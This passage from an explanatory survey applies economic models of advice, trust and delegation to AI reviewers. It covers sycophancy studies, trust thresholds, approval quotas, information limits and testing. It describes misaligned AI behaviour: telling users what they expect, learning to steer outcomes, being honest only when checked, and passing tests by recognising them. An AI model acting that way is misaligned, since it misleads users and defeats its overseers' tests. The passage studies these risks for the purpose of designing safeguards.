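A second version of the chatbot was told to make people feel confident about their leaning, which raised the 29-point difference to 59. This version brought people together less than the first, but it did not push them significantly further apart than having no chatbot.

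Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people allow for the usual amount of sycophancy but not for an increase. Similarly, a developer who subtracts a reviewer's usual 0.12 from every estimate will get results that are too high if the reviewer starts adding 0.24. People who used AI less than once a week, and so may have known less about how it behaves, also moved together less.

These results are compatible with Egorov and Sonin's model because even slanted advice can contain useful facts. For decisions with a right answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. According to the model, people would have learned more from an advisor that didn't flatter them. The experiment had no such advisor, but the more sycophantic version of the chatbot had a weaker effect, which is consistent with that prediction. For decisions that depend on personal values, the fact that people's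 decisions moved closer together doesn't show that they chose better.

The narrowing was at least marginally significant in only 10 of the 30 decisions, so an experiment with just one decision, such as the charity donation in the previous section, could easily miss it.

Competition for users may not make chatbots steadily more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people considered the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less willing to use it again. They also tested 102 other models and found no trend towards more sycophancy. But these findings don't show that users want less sycophancy than they get now. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that people trusted and preferred sycophantic models, even though the models harmed their judgment. Current chatbots may already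 be close to the level of sycophancy that users like best.

### Sycophancy without a reward for agreement

Removing approval from the reward might not be enough to prevent sycophancy, because the way users check answers can also encourage it. In Cheng and Reshidi's model, an AI company advertises how reliable its system is, but the system may be less reliable on the user's topic. The company wants the system to seem as reliable as advertised and gets no reward when the system agrees with the user.

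A more reliable system gives bolder answers because it puts more weight on its evidence and less on what the user already thought. Suppose a developer expects to release a component to 50% of users, while the evidence points to 90%. A system that gives its evidence a weight of 0.8 would honestly answer 82%, while a less reliable one with a weight of 0.4 would answer 66%. The less reliable system could seem more reliable by answering above 66%, which would overstate its disagreement with the developer, the opposite of sycophancy.

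If the user checks all answers equally often, the company does best with a system that exaggerates every answer. More checking reduces the exaggeration but never eliminates it. A check tends to expose the weaker system, because its answers are usually further from the truth. But people may check surprising answers more often than others. If the difference is large enough, the company's best policy moves at least some answers towards what the user already believes.

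A developer who investigates only the reviewer's unexpected recommendations may therefore be rewarding the reviewer for saying what the developer expects. Checking some recommendations at random would weaken this incentive, but in the model no pattern of checking makes complete honesty the reviewer's best policy.

Cheng and Reshidi's result is theoretical and depends on the company knowing how users check answers, but it could explain why sycophancy differs between topics. In the model, sycophancy disappears when the system is almost as reliable as advertised or when it has almost no information about the topic.

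### When a training reward acts like a payoff

All of these methods treat the score as something the advisor wants. A human consultant wants to earn a fee, but an AI system's reward is a number that a training algorithm uses to adjust its weights. Cheng and Reshidi avoid this difficulty by treating the company that trains the system as the decision maker, because a company wants customers and can train its system in whatever way attracts them.

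The comparison fits an AI system best when its reward depends on what people do with its advice. Suppose that, during training, a developer tries whichever repair the reviewer recommends, and the training algorithm reinforces reports that earn high scores. If the reviewer sometimes understates A, the reports that do so earn −0.09 instead of −0.24 and become more common. This can happen even if the reviewer is unaware that it is misleading anyone.

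The comparison is much weaker when the system learns only from past cases. A reviewer that learns to predict the recorded results of old repairs cannot change which repairs people tried, so misleading forecasts do not improve its score. An ordinary Brier score is then safe during training, but the reviewer may still steer people afterwards. Hudson warns that a system might learn to search for whichever forecast will score best, and start influencing results once it detects that it can. Companies could unintentionally produce the same effect by keeping only the models whose forecasts turn out to be most accurate.

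Promising a reward to an AI system whose weights no longer change can affect its advice only if the system already tries to earn rewards that people describe to it. In the cheap-talk experiment described earlier, language models gave almost the same reports whether the prompt told them to maximise their payoff or stressed honesty. A scoring rule written into a prompt may therefore have little effect, even if it would work well on a human consultant.

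A system can also learn something other than what its trainers meant to reward. Suppose a developer trains the reviewer with a strictly proper score, but scores it only on components whose faults the developer can later confirm. A reviewer that is always honest will earn the highest possible score, and so will one that is honest only when it expects the developer to find out the truth. The developer therefore cannot tell from the scores which of the two they have trained.

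## Limiting trust and authority when the advisor may be misaligned

A developer may not know whether a reviewer is always honest or honest only when someone will check. What the developer should do with the reviewer's advice then depends on λ, the probability that the reviewer is aligned, and on what a misaligned reviewer would do. The developer can also reduce the harm a misaligned reviewer could cause by limiting how many components it approves or what it sees.

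### How much trust a recommendation needs

If an aligned reviewer reports the truth and a misaligned one always says "release", a developer who follows the advice averages

0.3 − 0.7(1 − λ) = 0.7λ − 0.4,

which is positive only above the familiar cut-off of 4/7, or about 0.57.

A misaligned reviewer might want something other than releases. The most harmful one would say "release" for every unready component and "hold" for every ready one. The developer would then average

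0.3λ − 0.7(1 − λ) = λ − 0.7,

so the threshold rises to 0.7. The difference comes from the ready components, which a reviewer that wants releases still passes and the most harmful one blocks.

More generally, let G be the average gain from releasing everything that should be released, and L the average loss from releasing everything that shouldn't. In the release example, G is 0.3 and L is 0.7. When L is larger than G, the two thresholds are 1 − G ÷ L and L ÷ (L + G).

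| Chance that a component is ready | Loss from a bad release | Threshold if a misaligned reviewer always says "release" | Threshold if it does the most harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| 0.45 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Knowing what a misaligned reviewer wants helps a lot when the decision is close. It hardly helps when bad releases are very harmful, because both kinds of misaligned reviewer recommend every bad release.

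The less accurate a reviewer is, the more confident people must be that it is aligned before they follow its advice. If an aligned reviewer judges components correctly only 80% of the time, its advice adds 0.10 on average, while the most harmful use of the same knowledge subtracts 0.50. The threshold probability of alignment is then 0.50 ÷ (0.10 + 0.50), or about 0.83.

### Planning for the worst case

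The 0.7 threshold is a special case of a result by Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*. Their recipient knows the alignment probability but makes no assumptions about what a misaligned advisor would say. The recipient rates each way of responding to advice by

λ × (average payoff if the advisor is aligned) + (1 − λ) × (lowest average payoff that any false reports could cause)

and chooses the response with the highest total. Dworczak and Smolin stress that this recipient need not expect malice. They simply can't rule out any output from a misaligned system.

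This objective also rules out doing the opposite of what a likely liar recommends. If λ is 0.2 and a misaligned reviewer always lies, a developer who releases whenever the reviewer says "hold" averages 0.10. But a misaligned reviewer that expected this could tell the truth instead, and the developer would then release every unready component and no ready ones.

Someone who faces a yes-or-no decision with no information of their own generally does best to trust every recommendation or none. With more options or some private evidence, partial trust can be better. Dworczak and Smolin prove that the best rule for how much to trust can always be described by a trust region, a connected set of reported beliefs that the recipient takes at face value. The recipient replaces any report outside the region with the belief on the region's edge that would lead to the best decision if the report were true.

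In their main example, a doctor decides whether to order more tests for a patient who is equally likely to be sick or healthy. The doctor and an AI system each have separate evidence, and the probability of sickness it points to is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. A correct decision is worth the same in either case. Their formula gives these regions:

| Alignment probability | Reports the doctor takes at face value |
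|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | None |
| 0.6 | 45% to 55% |
| 0.75 | 36% to 64% |
| 0.9 | 24% to 76% |
| 0.99 | 8% to 92% |

If the advisor has a 75% chance of being aligned, the doctor treats its report of 95% as if it were 64%. She then orders tests if her own evidence puts the chance of sickness at 36% or more. If she had taken the 95% at face value, she would have ordered them at 5% or more.

To see why the edge is at 64%, imagine 1,000 patients, 750 assessed by an aligned AI and 250 by a misaligned one. The aligned AI reports a chance of sickness above 64% for 270 patients, whose true average is 82%. The misaligned AI does the most harm by giving high reports for its 125 patients who are probably healthy, whose true average is 25%. Over all 395 high reports, the average chance of sickness is 64%.

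This is also why the doctor doesn't have to commit to the rule in advance. Given how a worst-case AI would mix false reports with true ones, 64% is the correct posterior after a report of 95%, so she has no reason to depart from the rule once she sees the report. The recipient in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model who demanded near-certainty did have to make a binding threat. Dworczak and Smolin prove that a rule needing no commitment exists whenever there are finitely many possible reports and recipient types, and they construct one directly for cases with two states, such as the doctor's.

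The range of reports the doctor should accept shifts when one mistake is worse than the other. If missing a sick patient matters more than ordering an unnecessary test, the doctor should accept high reports more readily and be more sceptical of low ones.

Dworczak and Smolin recommend that organisations write such rules down before using an AI system, instead of judging its advice case by case. A recommendation outside the trusted range could trigger more tests, a second reader or a human sign-off. The doctor should also withhold her own evidence from the AI, much as a developer gains from hiding their threshold.

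### Why the number of states matters

With two possible states, advice is worthless in the worst case if the probability λ that the advisor is aligned is one half or less. Suppose an aligned reviewer reports truthfully whether a component is ready, and a misaligned one always lies. At λ = 0.5, ready and unready components both get the report "ready" half the time, so the report gives no information about the component. At a lower λ, a misaligned reviewer can make the report equally uninformative by lying less often.

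When λ is above one half, the report carries some information even if a misaligned reviewer always lies, because it is right with probability λ. That may not be enough to change a decision. At λ = 0.6, the reviewer is no better than the earlier private test that was right 60% of the time, and a developer with a prior of 0.3 would hold regardless of the report. λ must reach 0.7 before a report of "ready" raises that developer's posterior to one half.

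Hiding the truth is harder when there are many possible states. Suppose exactly one of ten modules is faulty, each is equally likely to be that one, and the developer has time to inspect only one. With probability λ, the reviewer is aligned and names the faulty module. A misaligned reviewer can make the answer uninformative only by keeping the overall chance that the faulty module is named to no more than 10%, which is impossible if λ is above 0.1. At λ = 0.2, inspecting the named module finds the fault at least 20% of the time, compared with 10% for a random choice.

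Dworczak and Smolin show that advice becomes useful only when the advisor is likely enough to be aligned. Depending on what the advisor knows, this threshold probability can be anywhere from one divided by the number of states to one half. The lower thresholds require a rich enough choice of actions. If the developer could only release or hold the whole program, the threshold would be at least one half, however many modules the program had. A developer who doubts a reviewer may therefore benefit more from asking it where to look for a fault than from asking it whether to release.

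### Fixing the number of approvals

Another approach is to limit the AI system itself. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies a designer who lets an AI decide which patients receive a risky treatment. The payoffs match those in the release decision, with treatment in place of release. The designer can't check individual decisions, but can count how many patients the AI treats and control what information it sees. Fudenberg and Liang judge each set of limits by a weighted average of the best and worst possible results. In the release example, where the reviewer is certain to know which components are ready, the weight on the best result is the alignment probability.

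Suppose the developer requires the reviewer to approve exactly 30 components in every 100. An aligned reviewer approves the 30 ready ones, so the developer still averages 0.3. A misaligned reviewer can do no worse than approve 30 unready ones, for an average of −0.3. Without the quota, it could approve all 70 unready components and reject the 30 ready ones, for an average of −0.7. With the quota, using the reviewer pays if

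0.3λ − 0.3(1 − λ) > 0,

so the required alignment probability falls from 0.7 to 0.5.

| Approvals per 100 components | Developer's average if the reviewer is aligned | Worst average if it is misaligned | Required alignment probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.30 | −0.70 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.20 | −0.40 | 0.67 |

Cutting the quota from 30 to 10 reduces the possible loss and the possible gain by the same amount and leaves the required probability at 0.5. Fudenberg and Liang prove that this one-for-one trade-off holds whatever the baseline chance of success, as long as the AI's information is unrestricted. They therefore caution against relying on approval rates alone.

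Quotas also work less well in small batches. If each component is independently ready with probability 0.3, a batch of 100 will often contain more or fewer than 30 ready ones. An aligned reviewer who must approve exactly 30 would sometimes include unready components, which lowers the developer's average to about 0.26 and raises the required probability to about 0.53. A ceiling of 30 would avoid this problem, because the reviewer could approve fewer.

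Checking that the reviewer's claims fit the overall share of ready components is a much weaker safeguard. An earlier version of *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) used such a check and had no fixed approval rate. Under this check, a misaligned reviewer could claim that each of 60 components had a 50% chance of being ready. This would fit the known total of 30, but all 60 could be unready, and the developer would then lose 0.6 per component.

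A quota works better against the reviewer in the original example, which wants components released but doesn't care which ones. The quota fixes the number of releases at 30 whatever the reviewer recommends, so the result depends on whether it slightly prefers releasing sound components or faulty ones, as with Lin and Liu's credible policies.

### Restricting what the reviewer sees

Limiting the AI's information can improve the trade-off that quotas leave unchanged. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 components are ready, and the AI reviewer sees only the results of a strict check. The check passes 100 of the ready components and none of the unready ones. The reviewer can't tell the other 900 components apart, and 200 of them are ready. The developer requires exactly 100 approvals.

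An aligned reviewer approves the 100 components that passed, while a misaligned one approves 100 of the others. Because the misaligned reviewer can't pick out the worst of them, about 22 of those it approves are ready. The developer gains 0.10 per component if the reviewer is aligned and loses only about 0.06 if it is misaligned.

| Ready components the reviewer can identify, per 1,000 (equal to the quota) | Gain if aligned | Worst loss if misaligned | Required alignment probability |
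|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.36 |

As the quota shrinks towards zero, the required probability approaches about 0.29. The gain shrinks too, so the tightest limits suit only developers with serious doubts. At an alignment probability of 0.5, the developer does best by letting the reviewer identify about 163 ready components. At 0.65 or above, the developer does best with no restriction on its information.

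Fudenberg and Liang show that the best limits are one-sided. When success is unlikely, the AI should be able to identify clear successes but not clear failures. The developer would hold most components anyway, so an aligned AI has little need to know which ones are certain to fail, while a misaligned AI could fill its quota with them. When success is likely, the AI should be able to identify clear failures but not clear successes, which a misaligned AI would block.

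They also find that a designer who grows more confident in an AI should rely on it first for the groups whose baseline chance of success is nearest one half. Their example has three age groups, with success rates of 4/9, 7/10 and 1/10. If the designer chooses the best limits for each group, relying on the AI is worthwhile when the probability that it is aligned exceeds about 0.10, 0.29 and 0.44 respectively. For groups near one half, the designer can give the AI information that never singles out a very bad choice, so its worst selections do little harm. This ranking depends on the information limits, since with quotas alone the required probability would be 0.5 for every group.

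Enforcing the limits would be the hard part in practice. The designer in the model must know how much the features could reveal, even without knowing which ones predict success. Fudenberg and Liang leave open how to derive such bounds from real data. If a developer withheld the list of failed tests from an AI reviewer, the reviewer might still infer most of the failures from the code. Withholding the list would also make the reviewer less useful for repairing faults, an effect the model ignores.

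### Keeping the decision or handing it over

A developer could also let the reviewer make the decision, within limits. Holmström's *On the Theory of Delegation* began the study of this choice, in which someone who can't use payments to influence an informed agent limits the agent's options. Keeping the decision wastes information, because a biased agent can't credibly report everything it knows. Handing the decision over uses all the information but lets the agent act on its bias.

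Delegating a decision to the advisor is often better than only listening to the advice. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, finds that this holds as long as the conflict of interest is not too large compared with the decision maker's uncertainty. The earlier example illustrates this, with a reviewer who always wants a component to reach a share of users that is b higher than the right one. The table gives the developer's average loss under three arrangements. In the last, the reviewer chooses the share but can't go above 1 − b, the best ceiling for the developer.

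| Bias b | Developer decides after the best cheap talk | Reviewer decides freely | Reviewer decides below the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.035 | 0.013 | 0.012 |
| 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.052 | 0.042 |
| 0.40 | 0.083 | 0.117 | 0.075 |

At a bias of 0.25, the reviewer's advice is worthless, yet the developer is better off letting the reviewer decide. At 0.40, unlimited delegation leaves the developer worse off than ignoring the reviewer, but delegation with a ceiling still helps a little.

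Ceilings can also work when the developer knows very little about the agent's information. *Random Cap* (2026) shows that a ceiling drawn at random gives the best worst-case guarantee, even compared with far more elaborate rules. Randomizing makes it harder for bad luck to coincide with one particular ceiling. In *Prior-Free Delegation*, McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026) study delegation by someone who doesn't know how likely the different states are. They also allow random rules, though randomness has the drawback of making the final decision more variable. They find that when the agent decides several separate matters, setting limits for each one separately is best under certain symmetry conditions.

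The release decision is much less suited to delegation, because the only options are yes and no and the reviewer always prefers yes. If it were delegated, the reviewer would release every component, for an average of −0.4. Dessein finds that keeping a right of veto usually hurts the decision maker unless the conflict of interest is extreme, as it is here. If the reviewer is aligned with probability λ and otherwise always releases, delegation averages 0.7λ − 0.4, the same as always following its advice.

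*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies a distinction by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. A developer who never overrules the reviewer has therefore delegated the decision, whatever the official procedure. Requiring a human to sign off on each release protects the developer only if that person sometimes has grounds to refuse and is willing to do so.

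In *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024), a person who delegates to a misaligned agent can end up worse off when the agent learns more. Suppose a developer gains 1 when a ready component is released and loses 1 when an unready one is, so the developer wants a component released only if the chance that it is ready is at least 0.5. The reviewer releases components at 0.35 or above. With only the prior of 0.3, the reviewer holds everything, as the developer wants. If the reviewer gets a test that is right 60% of the time, a pass raises its estimate to 0.39, so it releases the components that pass and the developer averages −0.10. With a test that is right 80% of the time, the developer averages 0.10.

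Quotas can make delegation safe even when the developer doesn't know the agent's preferences. *Aligned Delegation* (Frankel, 2014) studies a principal who delegates many decisions and wants the best worst-case outcome across all the preferences the agent might have. The principal can simply ask the agent to rank the cases, or give it a budget or quota. Every type of agent then behaves as if it shared the principal's preferences. *Selecting Applicants* (Frankel, 2021) applies a related idea to hiring, where a firm may let a manager accept any group of applicants whose average test score is high enough.

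Frankel's results differ from Fudenberg and Liang's because they assume different kinds of misalignment. Suppose a reviewer wants far more releases than the developer does but, for any given number of releases, prefers sound components. Under a quota of 30 in 100, it chooses the 30 ready ones, and the developer averages the full 0.3. An agent that wants to do harm fills the same quota with unready components. A quota is therefore close to a complete solution for an AI that training has made too eager to approve, but only a partial one for an AI that might want particular faulty components released.

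The number of decisions an AI system can make also matters. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that a capable but misaligned agent can be a better choice than a perfectly aligned one with less reach. For example, a trusted human expert who can review only 100 of 1,000 components gains the developer 30 in total. An AI reviewer with an alignment probability of 0.8 that reviews all 1,000 gains an average of at least 0.10 on each, or at least 100 in total. But if the AI is misaligned, the developer could lose 700.

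### Where the alignment probability could come from

All of these calculations need an estimate of the probability that the advisor is aligned. A record of good behavior can raise that estimate, but only to the extent that a misaligned advisor would have behaved differently. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) propose testing the AI on tasks it can't distinguish from real ones. The AI can't remember earlier tests, so it has to behave well with the same probability in every test and in real use.

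Suppose the developer uses the AI only if it behaves well in all N tests. If the developer does use it, a misaligned AI gains R by misbehaving and loses 1 by behaving well. Its average payoff is

p^N × [R(1 − p) − p],

which is highest when p = N ÷ (N + 1) × R ÷ (R + 1). If R is 1, it passes a single test 25% of the time and ten tests only 0.04% of the time. Ten clean tests would then raise an alignment probability of 0.4 to more than 0.99. If R is 9, the AI is more willing to risk having to behave well in real use, so it passes all ten tests 13% of the time, and the alignment probability rises only to 0.83.

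Chen and colleagues prove that enough tests will expose nearly every misaligned AI, even one that sees some clues about whether it is being tested, provided that no clue appears only in real use. A misaligned AI that can recognise real use will behave well in every test, so passing will prove nothing. The same is true if the AI remembers its tests and the developer can't commit to a testing plan. To test an AI that reviews code, the developer would need test components that the AI couldn't distinguish from new ones, but an AI that has read a great deal of code may well notice a planted fault.

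Without such tests, the alignment probability may be little more than a guess, and possibly a biased one. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports laboratory evidence that people expect an AI to choose as humans would, and as they themselves would. Its model shows how these mistaken expectations can distort decisions about what to delegate. For example, a developer who would never approve a faulty component may be too confident that the AI reviewer wouldn't either.

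Even a developer who can only guess the probability that the advisor is aligned can compare how rules perform across the plausible range. The table gives the lowest average payoff per component in the release example at several of these probabilities.

| Rule | λ = 0 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow every recommendation | −0.70 | −0.30 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
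| Exactly 30 approvals per 100 | −0.30 | −0.06 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 10 approvals per 100, with restricted information | −0.06 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Ignore the reviewer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A developer who thinks the probability is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.8 can't tell whether following every recommendation would help or hurt. With the tightest limits, the reviewer is worth using anywhere in that range, though the gain is small. The 30-approval quota does no harm if the reviewer is aligned, apart from the effect of variation between batches, and it more than halves the greatest possible loss if the reviewer is misaligned.

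Averages understate the risk of that loss when one system reviews everything. If the system has a 0.8 probability of being aligned, following all its recommendations on 1,000 components gains at least 100 on average. That average combines an 80% chance of gaining 300 with a 20% chance of losing as much as 700. Reviewing more components with the same system doesn't even out the risk, because a misaligned reviewer is misaligned for all of them.

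## Consulting several advisors with different interests

Adding a second reviewer can protect a developer from a misaligned first reviewer if the second has a reason to reveal what the first hides and the developer can tell which of them to believe.

### Opposed reviewers that keep to their policies

Suppose the developer consults two AI reviewers that both know whether each component is ready. One gains 1 from every release, as before, and the other gains 1 every time the developer holds a component back. Their biases cancel on average, because their payoffs add up to 1 whatever the developer does.

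If both reviewers can commit to their policies, the developer gets the full 0.3. The pro-release reviewer would like to pass 300 unready components along with the 300 ready ones, but the pro-hold reviewer would then gain by revealing which are unready. If the pro-hold reviewer tried to hide which components were ready, the pro-release reviewer would gain by pointing them out. Until the developer makes every decision correctly, one of the reviewers has a reason to reveal more.

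Two reviewers that both favor release don't give the developer this protection. Both can recommend the same 300 unready components, and neither gains by revealing that they are unready, so the developer averages 0, as with one reviewer. If each reviewer instead independently recommended a random 3/7 of the unready components, only about 18% of unready components would get two recommendations, and a developer who required two before releasing a component would average 0.17. But reviewers that expected this requirement could each recommend a random 65% of the unready components. Then 3/7 of all unready components would get two recommendations, and the developer would average 0 again.

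Opposed reviewers don't help either if neither knows about the other. The pro-release reviewer follows the 3/7 policy, and the pro-hold reviewer says nothing because it expects the developer to hold anyway. The developer still averages 0. Collina and colleagues give a similar example in which a prosecutor and a defence lawyer advise a judge whose payoff is the sum of theirs. When each lawyer plans as if the other didn't exist, the judge averages 5/3, the same as with no advice, whereas she would get 2 if she knew the truth.

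Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) show in *Competition in Persuasion* that competition between advisors can increase or reduce the information they reveal, even when they can commit. They identify the condition under which competing advisors, whatever their interests, never reveal less than they would if they colluded. Roughly, each advisor must be able to add any available information by itself, regardless of what the others do. This fails if, for example, one reviewer has an encrypted test log and the other has the key. If neither publishes, neither can change anything by publishing alone, so the developer may hold every component even when both reviewers want releases. If the reviewers cooperated, they would publish both the log and the key, and the developer would release at least the 300 ready components.

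People in a laboratory behaved much as the theory predicts. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye compared a single sender with two competing senders who revealed information publicly, one after the other. Single senders tended to use a noisy policy, and receivers followed their suggestions. Competing senders revealed more information in total, and the one who went first used the noisy policy less often.

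Reviewers that can't commit can have a similar effect if they hold evidence. In the earlier example, where 70% of components were ready, a pro-release reviewer with proof about 30% of the components didn't help the developer because it hid the bad news. A pro-hold reviewer with the same chance of holding proof would expose 90 of the 300 unready components in every 1,000, raising the developer's average from 0.40 to 0.49. Another pro-release reviewer would add nothing because it would also hide bad news.

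However, this assumes that reviewers search just as hard for evidence when others are also searching. Kartik, Lee and Suen, in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, study experts who must spend resources to acquire information and can then conceal it. An expert's silence arouses suspicion, but other experts' findings can correct part of that suspicion, so each expert has less reason to investigate when others are present. The decision maker may do better with one biased expert than with two, even if the second has the opposite bias. In the example above, if a rival's presence cut the pro-hold reviewer's chance of finding proof from 30% to 20%, the developer's average would fall from 0.49 to 0.46.

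### Opposed reviewers that nothing binds

With cheap talk, the developer learns nothing useful from the two opposed reviewers. Suppose the pro-release reviewer says a component is ready and the pro-hold reviewer says it isn't. Either could be lying. The developer would have to hold after such a disagreement to discourage the pro-release reviewer from lying about unready components, but release to discourage the pro-hold reviewer from lying about ready ones. The developer can't do both, so no informative equilibrium exists.

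Consulting two biased advisors can help if they are not too extreme. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies two experts who both know the right position on a scale and speak in turn, the second having heard the first. The experts never reveal everything in equilibrium. If both want a higher number than the decision maker does, consulting both is no better than consulting only the less biased one. If one wants a higher number and the other a lower one, consulting both is better, because they reveal the truth completely over part of the scale. This can happen even if each would reveal nothing when consulted alone. An earlier version of the paper (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) adds that consulting two extremists has no value, and that the benefit disappears if an extremist speaks last.

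How far advisors with the same bias can steer a decision depends heavily on whether they report separately or in turn. Suppose two reviewers both want the developer to give a component to 12 percentage points more users than is right. The developer asks each reviewer separately for a number and uses the lower one. If one reviewer is honest, the other gains nothing by exaggerating, because the developer will ignore the higher number. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium. But if the reviewers speak in turn, the second can match an inflated number from the first. They could also agree in advance to add 12 percentage points each. Neither would gain by breaking the agreement, because both would get exactly what they wanted.

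Separate questioning can also work when the biases are opposite. *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (Ambrus and Takahashi, 2008) shows that full honesty is possible if the sizes of the two biases add up to no more than half the length of the scale. Biases of +0.12 and −0.12 easily meet this condition on a scale from 0 to 1, but the developer has to respond strangely to disagreements, such as when the upward-biased reviewer reports 0.6 and the downward-biased one reports 0.5.

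- If the truth is 0.5, the upward-biased reviewer is lying, and it gains from any choice between 0.5 and 0.74.
- If the truth is 0.6, the downward-biased reviewer is lying, and it gains from any choice between 0.36 and 0.6.

To ensure that neither reviewer gains by lying, the developer must choose 0.36 or less, or 0.74 or more. Either would be an unreasonable response to reports of 0.5 and 0.6, especially if one reviewer might have made an honest mistake. Ambrus and Takahashi find that requiring similar responses to similar reports can drastically reduce how much advisors reveal.

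### Asking each advisor about what it doesn't care about

Disagreements are less of a problem when the decision has several dimensions. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) proves that two or more advisors can usually reveal everything in such cases, however large their conflicts of interest. The decision maker uses each advisor's report only on a question where that advisor has no bias.

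Ambrus and Takahashi give the example of a policymaker who divides a budget between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants too much spent on education, and a right-wing analyst wants too much spent on the military. The policymaker bases education spending on the right-wing analyst's report and military spending on the left-wing analyst's report, then gives the rest to healthcare. The right-wing analyst can then only move money between education and healthcare, and has no reason to lie because they agree with the policymaker about that split. The method usually works as long as the two analysts' biases don't fall along the same line.

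Consulting several advisors can fail to reveal everything they know when the policymaker's choices are limited. Suppose the budget is 100 and the left-wing analyst correctly reports that the military needs 70. If the right-wing analyst claims that education needs 50, no possible budget matches both reports. The policymaker needs a response that doesn't reward whoever caused the contradiction, but such a response may not exist. Ambrus and Takahashi prove that if the advisors' biases are large and don't point in similar directions, full revelation is impossible when the set of choices is bounded.

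A developer could still use this idea. A reviewer biased toward releasing every component may have no preference about which of two modules to repair, so its answer to that question is more trustworthy than its advice on whether to release them.

### When a weighted average of biased advisors matches the user

Real advisors are rarely pure partisans. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina and colleagues consider AI advisors that each care partly about what the user wants and partly about something else. Their main condition is that some weighted average of the advisors' payoffs comes close to the user's own. Write U_i(a, ω) for advisor i's payoff from action a in state ω, and u for the user's. There must be weights w_i, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and state

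|Σ_i w_i U_i(a, ω) + c − u(a, ω)| ≤ ε.

In geometric terms, the user's payoff function lies within ε of the convex hull of the advisors' payoff functions (the set of all their weighted averages), up to a constant. Nobody has to know which weights give an average this close to the user's payoff function.

For example, suppose a doctor can prescribe one of three drugs and consults three medical AI systems, each sponsored by the maker of a different drug. Each system's payoff is the patient's benefit, plus 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. The average payoff of the three systems is then the patient's benefit plus 0.1, whichever drug the doctor chooses. Because the bias in the average is constant, ε is 0.

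The release decision works the same way if each reviewer receives the developer's payoff plus a bonus, for example an extra 2 for a release for one reviewer and an extra 1 for a hold for the other. If their payoffs are averaged with weights of 1/3 and 2/3, the bonuses add 2/3 to either decision, so biases of different sizes can still cancel. The pure partisans from the start of this section don't meet the condition, because no average of their payoffs depends on whether a component is ready. They still reveal everything, but because each gains whatever the other loses.

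Collina and colleagues prove three main results under different assumptions about the user. In all three, the AI providers commit to how their systems will respond.

| What the user does | What else must hold | What the user is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Knows every AI's policy, talks to all of them and makes the best use of the answers | One perfectly aligned AI could teach the user the best action | The best possible payoff, minus 2ε |
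| Talks to all of them, honestly reports their current estimates and sometimes picks a worse option | What the user knows and what the AIs know overlap enough | The best possible payoff, minus 2ε and allowances for errors in estimating and choosing |
| Tests every AI, then uses only the best one | Nothing more | What one perfectly aligned AI would provide, minus 2ε |

The first result has a short proof. In equilibrium, no provider can gain by switching to telling the user everything. The user would make the same decisions whichever provider switched, so every provider does at least as well in equilibrium as under full honesty. Any weighted average of the providers' payoffs is therefore also at least as high in equilibrium. One such average nearly equals the user's own payoff, so the user can't be much worse off than under full honesty.

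In the second result, the user chooses option a with probability proportional to e^(s × value of a), where a higher s means fewer mistakes. If release is worth 0.1 more than holding and s is 10, the user releases 73% of the time. This is more realistic than perfect reasoning, but with two options and payoffs between 0 and 1, the proof requires about 600 trillion rounds of conversation to guarantee estimates within 0.1 of the truth with 99% probability. Real conversations might converge much sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

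The third result suits a company that tries several AI products and signs a contract with one. The company must be able to measure accurately how good its decisions would be with each product, and each provider must care about the company's decisions even when the company picks a rival. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) also studies someone who chooses between experts, but it assumes instead that each expert has some chance of being unbiased and that its rivals don't know whether it is. According to Collina and colleagues, that possibility can be enough to make the experts fully informative.

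### Testing the condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether weighted averages of AI systems come closer to people's values than single systems do. They had GPT-4.1-mini play an ordinary person rating 1,000 scenarios from ETHICS, a collection of moral judgement questions, and treated the ratings as the user's values. They then created 100 advisors by rewording the prompt. The best weighted average had about 52% less squared error than the best single advisor.

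For films, they used real people's average ratings from the MovieLens database, and the reduction was about 71%. A plain average of all the advisors did worse than the best single one, so the weights matter. They found a similar advantage for combinations when comparing nine language models' opinions with individual Americans' answers to Pew Research surveys.

These errors are averages, but the condition limits the largest error over all actions and states, so a combination that matches a user well on most questions could still be badly wrong on an important one. The ETHICS test is also easy, because the same model played both the user and the advisors. It could not detect an error that the model makes under every prompt.

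Collina and colleagues also simulated up to six AI systems competing for a user who picks the best one. Each system sent a single message, and the user had no information of their own. Systems that the user had not picked took turns offering policies that were better both for themselves and for the user. The user's payoff never fell below the theoretical guarantee, and adding a second system usually raised it considerably.

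The tests therefore support the condition in simple settings and show what happens in calculated equilibria. They did not involve deployed AI advisors competing to influence real users.

### Missing interests, shared errors and deals

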